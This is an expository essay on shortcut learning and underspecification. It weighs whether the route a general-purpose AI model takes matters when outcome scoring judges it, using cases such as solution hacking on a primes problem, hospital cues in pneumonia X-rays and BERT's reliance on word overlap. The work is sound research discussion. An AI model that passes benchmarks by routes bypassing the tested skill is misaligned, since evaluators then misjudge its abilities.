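# Whether shortcuts matter when a general-purpose AI model is judged by its results

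## What a shortcut is, and why the word is hard to apply to a general-purpose model

In machine learning, a shortcut is a way of producing correct test answers without using the skill the test was meant to measure. Researchers developed the idea using narrow models, each built for one task, such as telling cows from camels in photographs or finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. They disagree about whether the idea still applies to general-purpose models, which developers build to handle many kinds of task. People use such a model for its results, and it is not obvious that they should care how it gets them.

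### Six primes

*Right Answer, Wrong Method*, by Ren, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), describes a language model that has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number, N. The model takes the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, and concludes that the primes must lie near it. It then tests the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality and multiplies candidate runs together until one product equals N. The six primes it returns are correct, but the paper classes this as "solution hacking", its term for reaching a correct answer by guessing or search instead of the derivation that the problem targets. Ren and colleagues read this problem as targeting number-theoretic reasoning, and the model ran a local numerical search instead.

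The search leaves no doubt about the answer. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, apart from the order of the factors, so once six numbers have passed a sound primality test and their product is N, no other set of primes can multiply to N. There was also a good reason to search where it did. The sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, is the geometric mean of the six primes, and a mean lies between the smallest and largest of its numbers, so the six primes must straddle that value. Only five runs of six consecutive primes do. Adding these two observations to the arithmetic gives a complete proof.

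Ren and colleagues ask three questions about a suspect solution. Does the shortcut replace the step that the item is there to test? Does it bypass the targeted capability, or is it a legitimate way of exercising it? Does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that a candidate fits some of the constraints? They hold that the search fails on all three counts, on the last because it "verifies only that the discovered candidate matches the given product". But a matching product is conclusive here, given that the six numbers are prime, although the objection would be fair against most guessed answers. Their own list of legitimate techniques includes candidate testing, provided that it is the accepted method and the check is conclusive. A strict marker might still deduct something if the model never mentioned that prime factorization is unique, but Ren and colleagues allow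 a solver to cite an established theorem, and this is one. The verdict therefore depends on whether search is an accepted method for this item, which depends on what the item was there to test. Ren and colleagues concede the general point in an appendix, where they define solution hacking relative to a benchmark's "intended construct".

A benchmark is a set of test items with a fixed scoring method, and its construct is the skill or property that its designers want it to measure. Most science and mathematics benchmarks use outcome scoring, which grades only the final answer or end state and ignores the model's route. The route is the process that leads from the input to the answer, including any cues the model relies on. A cue is a feature of a test item that helps predict the right answer, whether or not it is relevant to the intended skill. In the primes problem, the word "consecutive"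 is a powerful cue because the sixth root is useful only if the primes are consecutive.

If the problem didn't say that the six primes were consecutive, they could be far apart, and the sixth root of N would no longer narrow the search. If N were longer instead, the same method would still work as long as the model could manage the arithmetic. Both changes are small examples of a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it.

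Other cues have far less to do with the question. Zewe, writing for MIT News, gives the example of a language model that links the grammatical pattern of "Where is Paris located?" with answers about places. The model might still answer "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning. Because the pattern is a good guide to ordinary questions, a test made up only of those would never expose the model's reliance on it.

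### The two parts of the definition

Unintended cues are an old problem in psychology. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) retells a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which surprised the experimenters because rats barely see colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for smell. Machine learning has several names for relying on unintended cues. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues) lists "superficial correlations", "right for wrong reasons" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that appeared to do simple intellectual tasks but was picking up involuntary signals from its handler.

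Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but does not "transfer to more challenging testing conditions", such as those of the real world. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that a trained network ends up with. In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the layout changes, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by their position.

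At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. This is underspecification, where several rules produce the same test score, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Finding out which rule the network used required testing it on pictures with a different layout.

Under the definition, a shortcut departs from the intended solution and fails to transfer. The rule in the toy example does both, since the intended solution was to go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues accept that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have firm expectations. They are less clear about the second condition. Their taxonomy separates shortcuts from the intended solution by failure on data of a different kind, but a few pages later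 they write that generalisation "by itself" is no part of shortcut learning, and treat unintended generalisation as the usual way a shortcut is discovered. This ambiguity matters little for a narrow model, because its designers wanted a rule that would work elsewhere, so a rule usually meets both conditions or neither.

The two claims need not both hold. The search for six primes departs from the intended solution, if Ren and colleagues are right about the intention, but it still transfers to longer numbers. It is therefore a shortcut on the first claim, but on the second only for problems in which the primes are not consecutive, which are different from the problem the model had to solve.

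Whether a solution transfers also depends on somebody's intention, but only about which answers are right. It can therefore still be separated from the question of whether the solver took a shortcut, which depends on how people meant the answers to be found. Intention matters to transfer because a network can generalise in a way nobody wanted. Image networks, for example, will label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, which Geirhos and colleagues describe as a failure to generalise in the intended direction. They also require a good test under changed conditions to have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out, for instance, testing an image classifier on white noise. In the primes task, everybody agrees on which six primes are right for any N. Agreement on how a solver should find them is much harder to reach, but a test of transfer doesn't need it.

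### Four reasons for objecting, and one set of X-rays

Researchers have complaints besides departure and failure to transfer. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examine what people in the field mean when they call a correlation spurious. In statistics the word has a settled meaning: the correlation is not causal, and arises by chance or from some third factor. Such a correlation can still be useful. The height of the tides is correlated with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both, so someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring the light.

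They searched Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and an open-access copy. From these they drew 200 at random, of which 49 were relevant, and added 16 that appeared repeatedly in the bibliographies. Both authors coded these 65 papers independently, then compared notes and agreed on a codebook with four reasons for objecting to a correlation. In a second round they applied the codebook to the remaining 513 papers and kept 222, for a total of 287. Only 12 of these, or 4%, defined spuriousness in causal terms.

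Coders found no fifth reason in the second round. This is weaker support for the list than it may seem, because coders who start with four categories will tend to find four. Bell and Wang also say that the list is not exhaustive and that work on agents may add to it. The counts record how authors justify their work in print and don't measure whether those justifications are good.

Their running example is a study of pneumonia detection that deserves a closer look than they give it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested the networks on new scans from the same systems and from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network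 ranks a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new scans from those two systems combined and 0.815 on the Indiana scans.

The first figure depended heavily on the mix of hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, ignoring the lungs, scores 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

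The drop in Indiana is not conclusive by itself, because the Indiana data had only 39 positive cases, which leaves a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885), and the patients were all outpatients. Another experiment in the study avoids most of these problems. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on new scans from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana, practically the same. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The network scored higher on the training hospitals because the hospital had become a better cue for pneumonia, and none of that improvement carried over to Indiana.

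Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from the pneumonia network, to name the hospital a scan came from. Its heatmaps picked out a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Bell and Wang retell the study as if the pneumonia network had read the token, which is not quite accurate. The hospital network was right on more than 99.9% of the scans from the two training systems, and it did not need the token, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Nobody observed which features the pneumonia network used. The experiment with the altered rates supports a strong inference that it used the hospital.

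All four of the reasons apply to this network. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a paper can give several reasons.

| Reason | Papers, out of 287 | Complaint about the pneumonia network | What the complaint requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | It does worse on scans from another hospital system | A choice of the conditions that matter |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | The hospital is not a sign of disease in the lungs | A statement of the task |
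| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | A wrong reading can injure a patient | A definition of the harms to avoid |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | A physician would not read the scan that way | A stable account of how people do it |

Some of these complaints are weaker than others. The hospital is irrelevant to reading lungs but highly relevant to predicting which scans in this particular set are labeled "pneumonia", and a forecaster who ignored it would lose useful information. The complaint about human-likeness is no stronger. Zech and colleagues point out that physicians diagnose pneumonia using the patient's history and clinical presentation as well as the image. A physician who knows that a third of the scans on her ward are positive may well take that into account.

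A shortcut can also cause harm when it transfers well to new hospitals. Zech and colleagues mention networks that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of the positive scans show a tube, so a network could learn to look for the tube. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a network might score well in one hospital after another. In an emergency department, though, it would be liable to miss patients who have not yet been treated, and they need the diagnosis most.

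### When nobody has specified a single task

Unlike the maker of a pneumonia detector, the maker of a general assistant cannot state the system's task in one line, so the four reasons apply differently to the assistant.

Relevance is the hardest criterion to apply to a general-purpose model, because a cue can only be relevant to a task, and such a model has no single task. Each request does supply a task, but it usually specifies the result the user wants and not how to reach it. In the primes problem, the request was for six primes. Ren and colleagues used a neutral prompt that didn't mention hacking, so nothing in it ruled out a search. The sixth root was therefore relevant to the request, and irrelevant only to the construct the benchmark was meant to measure. An examiner who wants to know whether a model can do number theory can reasonably discount the search, because it is poor evidence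 of that ability. That doesn't mean someone who just needed N factorised got less than they asked for.

Judging whether a model is human-like requires a standard of human performance to compare it with. Bell and Wang doubt that a stable account of human performance exists even for vision, where findings from American undergraduates often fail to hold in other societies. They add that many developers openly aim to surpass human performance. Geirhos and colleagues similarly concede that in medicine one may want something better than the human rule. The primes example is also hard to judge by this standard, because a human mathematician with a computer might well have done what the model did.

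Generalizability and harmfulness need neither a single stated task nor a human comparison. Whatever people use a model for, one can ask whether its answers stay right when conditions change and whether its errors hurt anyone. Both reasons still depend on human choices. No rule works under every conceivable change of conditions, so a demand for unlimited generalization would make every correlation spurious, and Bell and Wang complain that authors who appeal to generalizability rarely say which conditions they have in mind. A "natural" shift could mean photographs from another city or from another continent. The designers of a narrow model can at least list the relevant conditions, but the users of a general-purpose model decide them one request at a time, and the list has no obvious end. Generalizability therefore still applies to general-purpose models, but it is harder to apply to them,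 even though more depends on it there.

Harm is a separate reason to object to relying on a correlation, although people will also dispute how to define harm. Online abuse targets minority groups more than others, so a filter that treats any mention of such a group as a sign of abuse relies on a true and stable correlation. But it will also delete many innocent posts by and about those groups.

For a general-purpose model, most of the dispute is about generalizability. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes views close to each side's, from Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

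On the outcome view, which is closer to Bubeck's, a general-purpose model may use any reliable method of reaching a correct result. If its answers are right and stay right, outcome scoring has measured what matters.

On the route view, which is nearer to Mitchell's, how a model reaches its answers matters because it predicts whether the model will fail when conditions change. Two models with the same score may therefore deserve different degrees of trust.

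Neither side would defend the pneumonia network after seeing the Indiana results, but they would disagree about the six primes. Someone who holds the outcome view gives the search full credit, while someone who holds the route view will ask what the model does when the primes are no longer consecutive.

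## The case that any reliable route is legitimate

Bubeck plainly stated the attitude behind the outcome view to Quanta Magazine. He said OpenAI is trying to build models that solve important problems, and that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than to object that they can do it only because of this or that.

Bubeck also compared an AI model's reasoning to a human's, which the outcome view doesn't require. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, solved a famous open problem in mathematics. When the interviewer asked whether a proof-checking program had helped, Bubeck replied that the model "is reasoning like a human would". There is evidence against claims of this kind. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that in some open models between 30% and 60% of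 the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to benchmark mathematics questions. This casts doubt on the idea that the models reason as their text suggests, but it doesn't affect the argument that only correct answers matter, so the outcome view is stronger without the comparison to human reasoning.

### Three versions of the view

People who hold the outcome view can mean different things by it. On a strict version, a model's route to an answer never matters. On a results version, the route matters only if it changes the results. On a missing-cue version, it matters only if it relies on a cue that will be missing when people use the model.

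The strict version is hard to defend. It implies that a hospital in Indiana should not have cared that its new pneumonia detector probably worked by recognising other hospitals. A defender might reply that the detector's errors in Indiana are themselves results, and so already count. But then the route matters because it helps predict those errors, which is the results version. The strict version is safe only for an answer that somebody already knows is right, because how the answer was reached can't then make it wrong.

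The missing-cue version gives developers something definite to look for before they release a model, but it doesn't cover cases where a cue remains present and stops predicting the outcome. Suppose that the pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai fell to the level at the NIH. The scans would carry the same signs of the hospital as before, and the network would go on ranking them above the NIH scans even though pneumonia was no longer more common at Mount Sinai. Using a model can also break the link between a cue and an outcome. A neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who could do without intensive care, "asthma" would still have been in the record, but those patients would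 no longer have received the treatment that made the prediction true.

So the cue has to be present and stay connected to the right answer, even after people start acting on what the model tells them. With that amendment, the missing-cue version comes close to the results version, which is the best one to defend. If two models would give the same answers to every request anyone will ever make, it is hard to see what is wrong with either route. Someone who holds the route view can agree and still say that routes often change results, and that a test may not show this in time.

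### What the user asked for

The simplest argument for the outcome view is that users don't have to certify a model's ability the way examiners certify a student's. An examiner who gives full marks is vouching for how the student will do on next year's problems. Someone who only needs a number factorised has no reason to mind that the model bypassed the intended skill.

Even Mitchell agrees with much of this. She told Quanta Magazine that whether the process matters depends on the case, citing AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures. It relies on very complex statistical associations, she said, and "we don't know what they are, but they seem to work". If biologists can accept AlphaFold on those terms, mathematicians might accept a reasoning model too.

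But a user usually can't tell whether the answer she gets is right. She relies on how the model has done with other people's questions, so, much like the examiner, she is using marked answers to judge an unmarked one. This is why Mitchell also says that people want the right answer "for the right reason", so that they can trust the system.

AlphaFold is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it has one task. Each structure it predicts correctly is some reason to trust it with the next protein, and laboratories can check its predictions by measuring structures. A general assistant's record in competition mathematics is much less reason to trust its reading of a lease.

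A defender can reply that the user needs a record of how the model performs on questions like hers, and that "the right reason" adds nothing to that record. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, proposes a standard that both sides might accept, which is that a system should apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. But an algorithm is a kind of route, and people want one because it works on every instance of a problem, including those nobody has tried. The appeal to what users want therefore answers the complaint about the missing skill, but it doesn't give the user a reason to expect that the next answer will be right.

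### Checking the answer instead

Sometimes she doesn't need a record, because she can check the answer itself. Anyone with a computer can confirm that six numbers are prime and multiply to N. The program Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the proof came from insight, imitation or chance. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean for this check.

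A good check can make even a bad route usable. Suppose a model produces a correct proof in one out of 20 independent attempts. A user with a perfect checker will need 20 attempts on average to get a correct proof. The strict version of the outcome view is right in this case, because the quality of the route affects how much computing she pays for but not whether the proofs that pass the check are correct.

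Most checks are not perfect. Let p be the share of a model's attempts that are right, and f the share of wrong attempts that the check lets through, and suppose that the check passes every right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

A weak check doesn't replace a good route. If a model is right 5% of the time (p) and the check accepts 1% of its wrong answers (f), 84% of the accepted answers are right. If f rises to 5%, only 51% are right. With that same weaker check, a model that is right 90% of the time would reach 99.4%.

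Code that runs may still do the wrong thing, and programmers test it only on the inputs they have thought of. Even when Lean verifies a proof, a person has to check that the formal statement matches the problem the mathematician had in mind.

The answers to many requests can't practically be checked. A manager asks for a summary of a 300-page document because she has no time to read it, and checking the summary properly would mean reading the document. A ten-year forecast can't be checked for ten years. A manager with many summaries could sensibly compare 20 of them with the original documents and extend the result to the rest. But she would still be trusting the model's track record, which is a good guide to the other summaries only to the extent that their documents resemble the 20 she read.

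Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives a reason to be careful about that resemblance. He argues that reasoning models have improved so steadily in mathematics and coding because answers there are easy to verify, which gives developers a signal to train on. Instead of learning a general method, the model only has to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible result, which something else can then verify. Kambhampati calls this a working hypothesis, and Bubeck would not accept it. If it is right, the most impressive results come from the fields where users least need to know how the model reached an answer, and they are a poor guide to fields where nobody can check the answer.

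### Trusting a process without understanding it

A user who can't check an answer has to trust the process that produced it, but she may not have to understand that process. The best-known philosophical defence of this idea is process reliabilism, which Goldman proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). On this account, whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning its tendency to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning have that tendency, unlike wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation.

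A person can be justified in a belief without being able to defend it. Goldman's example is someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has long since forgotten that evidence. She may be unable to give her reasons, but she is still justified, because memory has preserved a belief that was well founded when she formed it.

Goldman also considers a world in which a benevolent demon arranges things so that wishful thinking usually comes true. He isn't sure whether wishful beliefs are justified there. One could accept that they are, or count only how a process does in an environment that nobody has arranged to suit it, or count only how it does in the actual world. Benchmarks can pose a similar puzzle. The training pictures suited the rule of the network that told stars from moons by their position, though nobody had set out to help it. Anyone who calls that network reliable therefore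 has to specify the environment in which it was reliable.

Goldman had in mind processes inside the believer's head, but a person who believes a computer's output relies on a process outside it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, adapt his theory to computer simulations, which take so many steps that no human could follow and check them all. They argue that researchers can be justified in believing a result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky one from an unreliable machine, makes a good cup tomorrow more likely.

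They are stricter than Goldman in one respect. For him it is enough that the process is reliable, whether or not anyone can show it. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, because a hidden fault can spoil everything downstream. A simulation of housing segregation, for instance, may start by placing households at random, and its results are worthless if the random-number generator isn't random. They list four sources of such reasons:

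- verification and validation, which test whether the program correctly implements its mathematical model and whether the results agree with measurements
- robustness analysis, which looks for a result that different models share and for the common structure that produces it
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

Only some of this carries over to a language model. Verification compares a program with a mathematical model that scientists wrote down beforehand, and nobody has written down how a language model should get from a question to an answer. Robustness analysis requires examining the structure of the models, which the outcome view is meant to make unnecessary. That leaves mostly the comparison of results with the facts, and the history. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general, as an alternative to justifying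 them by revealing their internal workings. But the theory was first developed for programs that people designed step by step, and it has less support when applied to systems that nobody designed that way.

Medicine may be a better precedent, since doctors have never been able to wait for full understanding. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Relying on theory has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Some writers on medical AI conclude that hospitals shouldn't give up accuracy to get a system they can explain.

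This argument is strong for the pneumonia detector's successor, provided that someone has tested it in the hospitals that will use it, but weaker for a general assistant. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions after trials in patients who have them, and people who apply that lesson to AI propose that a hospital use a system only for the tasks on which someone has validated it. A general assistant can meet that standard for at most a small part of what people do with it, because its users think of new tasks every day.

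Doctors also go beyond the trials. Their patients are often older or sicker than the people who took part, so doctors have to judge whether the results still apply. Some idea of how a drug works would help them make that judgment.

### One process, many descriptions

All these arguments use the word "reliable", whose meaning is less clear than it looks. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is obviously justified. But the sequence of events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and only a type of process can be reliable. Hers belongs to many types, which differ in reliability. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and identifying a nearby maple by the look of its leaves is more so. Because she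 looked through a window pane, she was also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally a very unreliable process.

The generality problem is the question of which of these types decides whether Smith's belief is justified. Goldman noticed it himself in 1979 and admitted that he couldn't give a precise answer. Conee and Feldman insist on a principled answer, because otherwise a philosopher can first decide whether a belief is justified and then choose a type that fits. They look for a rule in common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

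One of their cases resembles a shortcut. Smith and Jones both look at a leaf and conclude that the tree is an elm. Smith knows what elms look like. Jones has arbitrarily decided that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the tiny notches along the edge of the leaf, divides by six and gets nine. Only elms happen to have that number of notches, so Jones is as reliable as Smith if the process is "seeing just those notches and concluding that the tree is an elm". If it is "identifying trees by numerology", his method is unreliable and he was right by luck.

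Language models raise the same question in a more practical form. Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models work largely by what he calls approximate retrieval from their training data, something between matching patterns and reasoning. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model answers competition problems by recalling published solutions, and gets 98% of published problems right but 12% of new ones. When it answers a published problem correctly, was its route reliable?

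The reliability of the route depends on how it is described. If the route was "recalling the solution to a published problem", it is 98% reliable. If it was "answering competition problems by recall", there is no single figure, because reliability depends on the mix of published and unpublished problems. The model is right 89% of the time when nine in ten problems are published, but only 21% of the time when one in ten is. The model and everything that happened inside it when it answered this one problem are the same in both cases.

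The best reply is to choose the description that fits the use. Conee and Feldman themselves use a definition from the philosopher William Alston, on which a process is reliable if it would mostly yield truths in the sorts of situations people typically encounter. Recall is therefore reliable for a tutor going through past papers, who typically encounters published problems, but not for a mathematician with a new conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* makes a related distinction between local reliability, which is success in situations close to the one in question, and global reliability, which is success across all or many of a method's uses. A user needs local reliability, but an average score on a broad benchmark is closer to a measure of global reliability.

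This seems right but incomplete. The results version of the outcome view would recommend it, but the user now has to know whether her own problem is published or new, and that difference matters because the model works by recall. A tester who didn't suspect recall might have sorted the problems by topic or difficulty and noticed nothing odd. A tester can discover the difference from results alone, but only if she thinks to try new problems.

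Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that this problem is not specific to reliabilism. He imagines a doctor, Sandra, who uses a simple decision tree to judge whether a heart-attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She knows the tree is more reliable than doctors' own judgment. It checks whether the patient's lowest systolic blood pressure over the first 24 hours was above 91, whether he is older than 62.5, and whether he has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. The tree classifies him as low risk, and she believes it. Any sensible theory will count her belief as justified, and the obvious reason is that she knows the tree is reliable. But the process she used also belongs to countless other types, so everyone, reliabilist or not, must explain why using the tree is the type that matters.

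Philosophers haven't settled the point. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) answered Bishop by setting out a form of the problem that is specific to process reliabilism. According to PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, there is still no verdict on the proposed solutions.

Bishop's point does apply to the dispute about shortcuts, and it is a reason not to reject the outcome view too quickly. Someone who says that the pneumonia network "uses the hospital" has also chosen a description. It is just as true that the network "uses whatever was correlated with pneumonia in the training scans", and that description suggests different predictions. So defenders of the route view also need a way to choose between descriptions.

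Another of Bishop's characters, Paula, is more of a problem for people who rely on test scores. From noon until 4:55 she does a few thousand simple sums to balance her checkbook, and she spends the next five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends this optimism by saying it came from a highly reliable process, the one that produced her beliefs between noon and five. Nobody would accept this defense. Yet on a benchmark with 295 easy items and five hard ones, a model that got every easy item right and every hard item wrong would score 98%, and a user with a hard question might well find that score reassuring.

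### Routes that no human would take

The last argument is that critics of shortcuts are often just asking the model to do things as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call this "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that if a model matches human performance by a substantively different strategy, its solution must lack generality. Their example is a model that learns a general algorithm for addition different from the one people use. It would be odd to deny that such a model could add. Likewise, a model that picks the right option without seeing the question might be using a real skill that few people have.

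In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analyze hundreds of thousands of research articles and report that anthropomorphic language is widespread and growing in work on language models. They trace it to assumptions that may hold the research back, including that models must reason in natural language and that researchers should evaluate them on benchmarks originally meant for humans.

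Millière and Rathkopf identify a second bias, which is to treat every failure as proof that the model lacks the ability being tested. This directly challenges the route view, whose supporters often change the conditions of a test to see whether performance drops. In one dispute they describe, language models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Other researchers shuffled the alphabet and performance fell, which they took as a sign that the models had no general grasp of analogy. The original researchers replied that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which the models did badly without software tools. If so, the new test added a difficulty that has little to do with analogy. A drop under changed conditions is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the change kept the task equally difficult for the model as well as for people.

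One objection is that the route view doesn't require a human route, and most of the papers in Bell and Wang's survey didn't ask for one. Another draws on Millière and Rathkopf's own work. Tests made for people work because psychologists and teachers know a great deal about how people operate. A child who gets 50 sums right has rarely memorised all 50, so her teacher can expect her to get the next one right too. Millière and Rathkopf point out that we can't assume in advance that such background knowledge holds for language models. A non-human route is therefore not a fault, but it removes the usual reason for treating a high score as a sign of general ability.

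Millière and Rathkopf accept a strategy that gets the right answers only if it is also robust and general. A model that relied on a giant lookup table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, they say, because it couldn't deal with new ones. This supports the results version of the outcome view and contradicts the strict version. The table and an addition algorithm would get the same score on the memorised sums. Testing new sums would distinguish them, and examining the model's internals might too, so Millière and Rathkopf recommend combining careful behavioural experiments with studies of the mechanism.

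A model may not have a single route to its answers. In experiments on networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, a network could already have a general method while memorised answers interfered with it and lowered its score on new sums. The score reflected what the network could do only after a later stage of training had removed the memorised answers.

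## The case that the route predicts failure

People who hold the route view mainly worry that two models may reach the same score by different routes, and that a user will find out which route hers takes only when conditions change.

### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest statement of this argument. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Chance details of training then determine which of these models the developer gets.

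D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease, and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everybody is still susceptible, and cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately. For instance, growth of 0.25 a day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10. About 15% of the population has the disease at the peak with the first pair, and about 36% with the second. In their simulations, forecasts that fitted the same early data had peaks orders of magnitude apart.

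Models can also fail for what D'Amour and colleagues call structural reasons, when getting the best possible score on the training data requires using the cue. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, in which case a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. The pneumonia network seems to have failed for a structural reason too, because knowing the hospital helped to rank the combined scans. A structural failure should appear in every model trained on the same data. If the problem is underspecification, models that differ only in some arbitrary choice should score about the same on the ordinary test but differently on a harder one.

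D'Amour and colleagues tested this by training the same image network 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights. On ordinary photographs, the 50 networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. All 50 got much worse, but some got worse than others, and their scores on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which. When the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

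They found the same pattern in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions, which scored within about two points of each other. Then they altered the records used for testing by shifting the time of day of every entry and removing blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. A model that relied on the patient's physiology should have given much the same predictions, but the predictions got worse and the versions differed more from one another. Hospitals take most routine blood samples in the morning and often order extra ones at other times for patients who need closer watching, so the timing of a test is a cue to what the staff already suspect. Two versions that differed only in their random seed relied on such cues to very different degrees.

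In a preliminary trial, a version trained without the timestamps scored as well as the others on the ordinary test. This counts against the assumption that a model uses a cue because the cue improves its score. It also means that when the problem is underspecification, a developer may be able to get a better route without losing accuracy on the test.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The clearest early demonstration came from research on language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular task, which here was to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies were trained on the same dataset, MNLI. They differed only in the starting weights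 of the small final layer that gives the answer and in the order of the training examples.

Models trained on MNLI tend to pick up the cue that one sentence probably implies another if it contains all of the other's words. A test set called HANS includes pairs for which this cue gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same.

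On ordinary MNLI questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. On the HANS pairs where overlapping words pointed to the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%, while guessing would have scored 50%. On pairs that simply swapped two nouns, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", they scored between 0% and 66%.

Even the best model did only a little better than random guessing on these pairs, so the results don't show that some models had learned grammar and the others hadn't. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no model scored above 4% at rejecting the reversed claim that the senators helped the managers. Training on MNLI seems to have pushed all 100 models towards the cue, and chance decided how far most of them went. The higher-scoring models weren't just rejecting more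 pairs of every kind, because every model scored at least 93% on pairs where the overlap pointed to the right answer.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT, which they trained from scratch five times and then fine-tuned 20 times from each starting point. The MNLI scores again fell within a single point, from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between the models' MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order and 0 would mean that the rankings were unrelated. For finding a model that did well on HANS, picking the top scorer on MNLI would have been little better than choosing at random.

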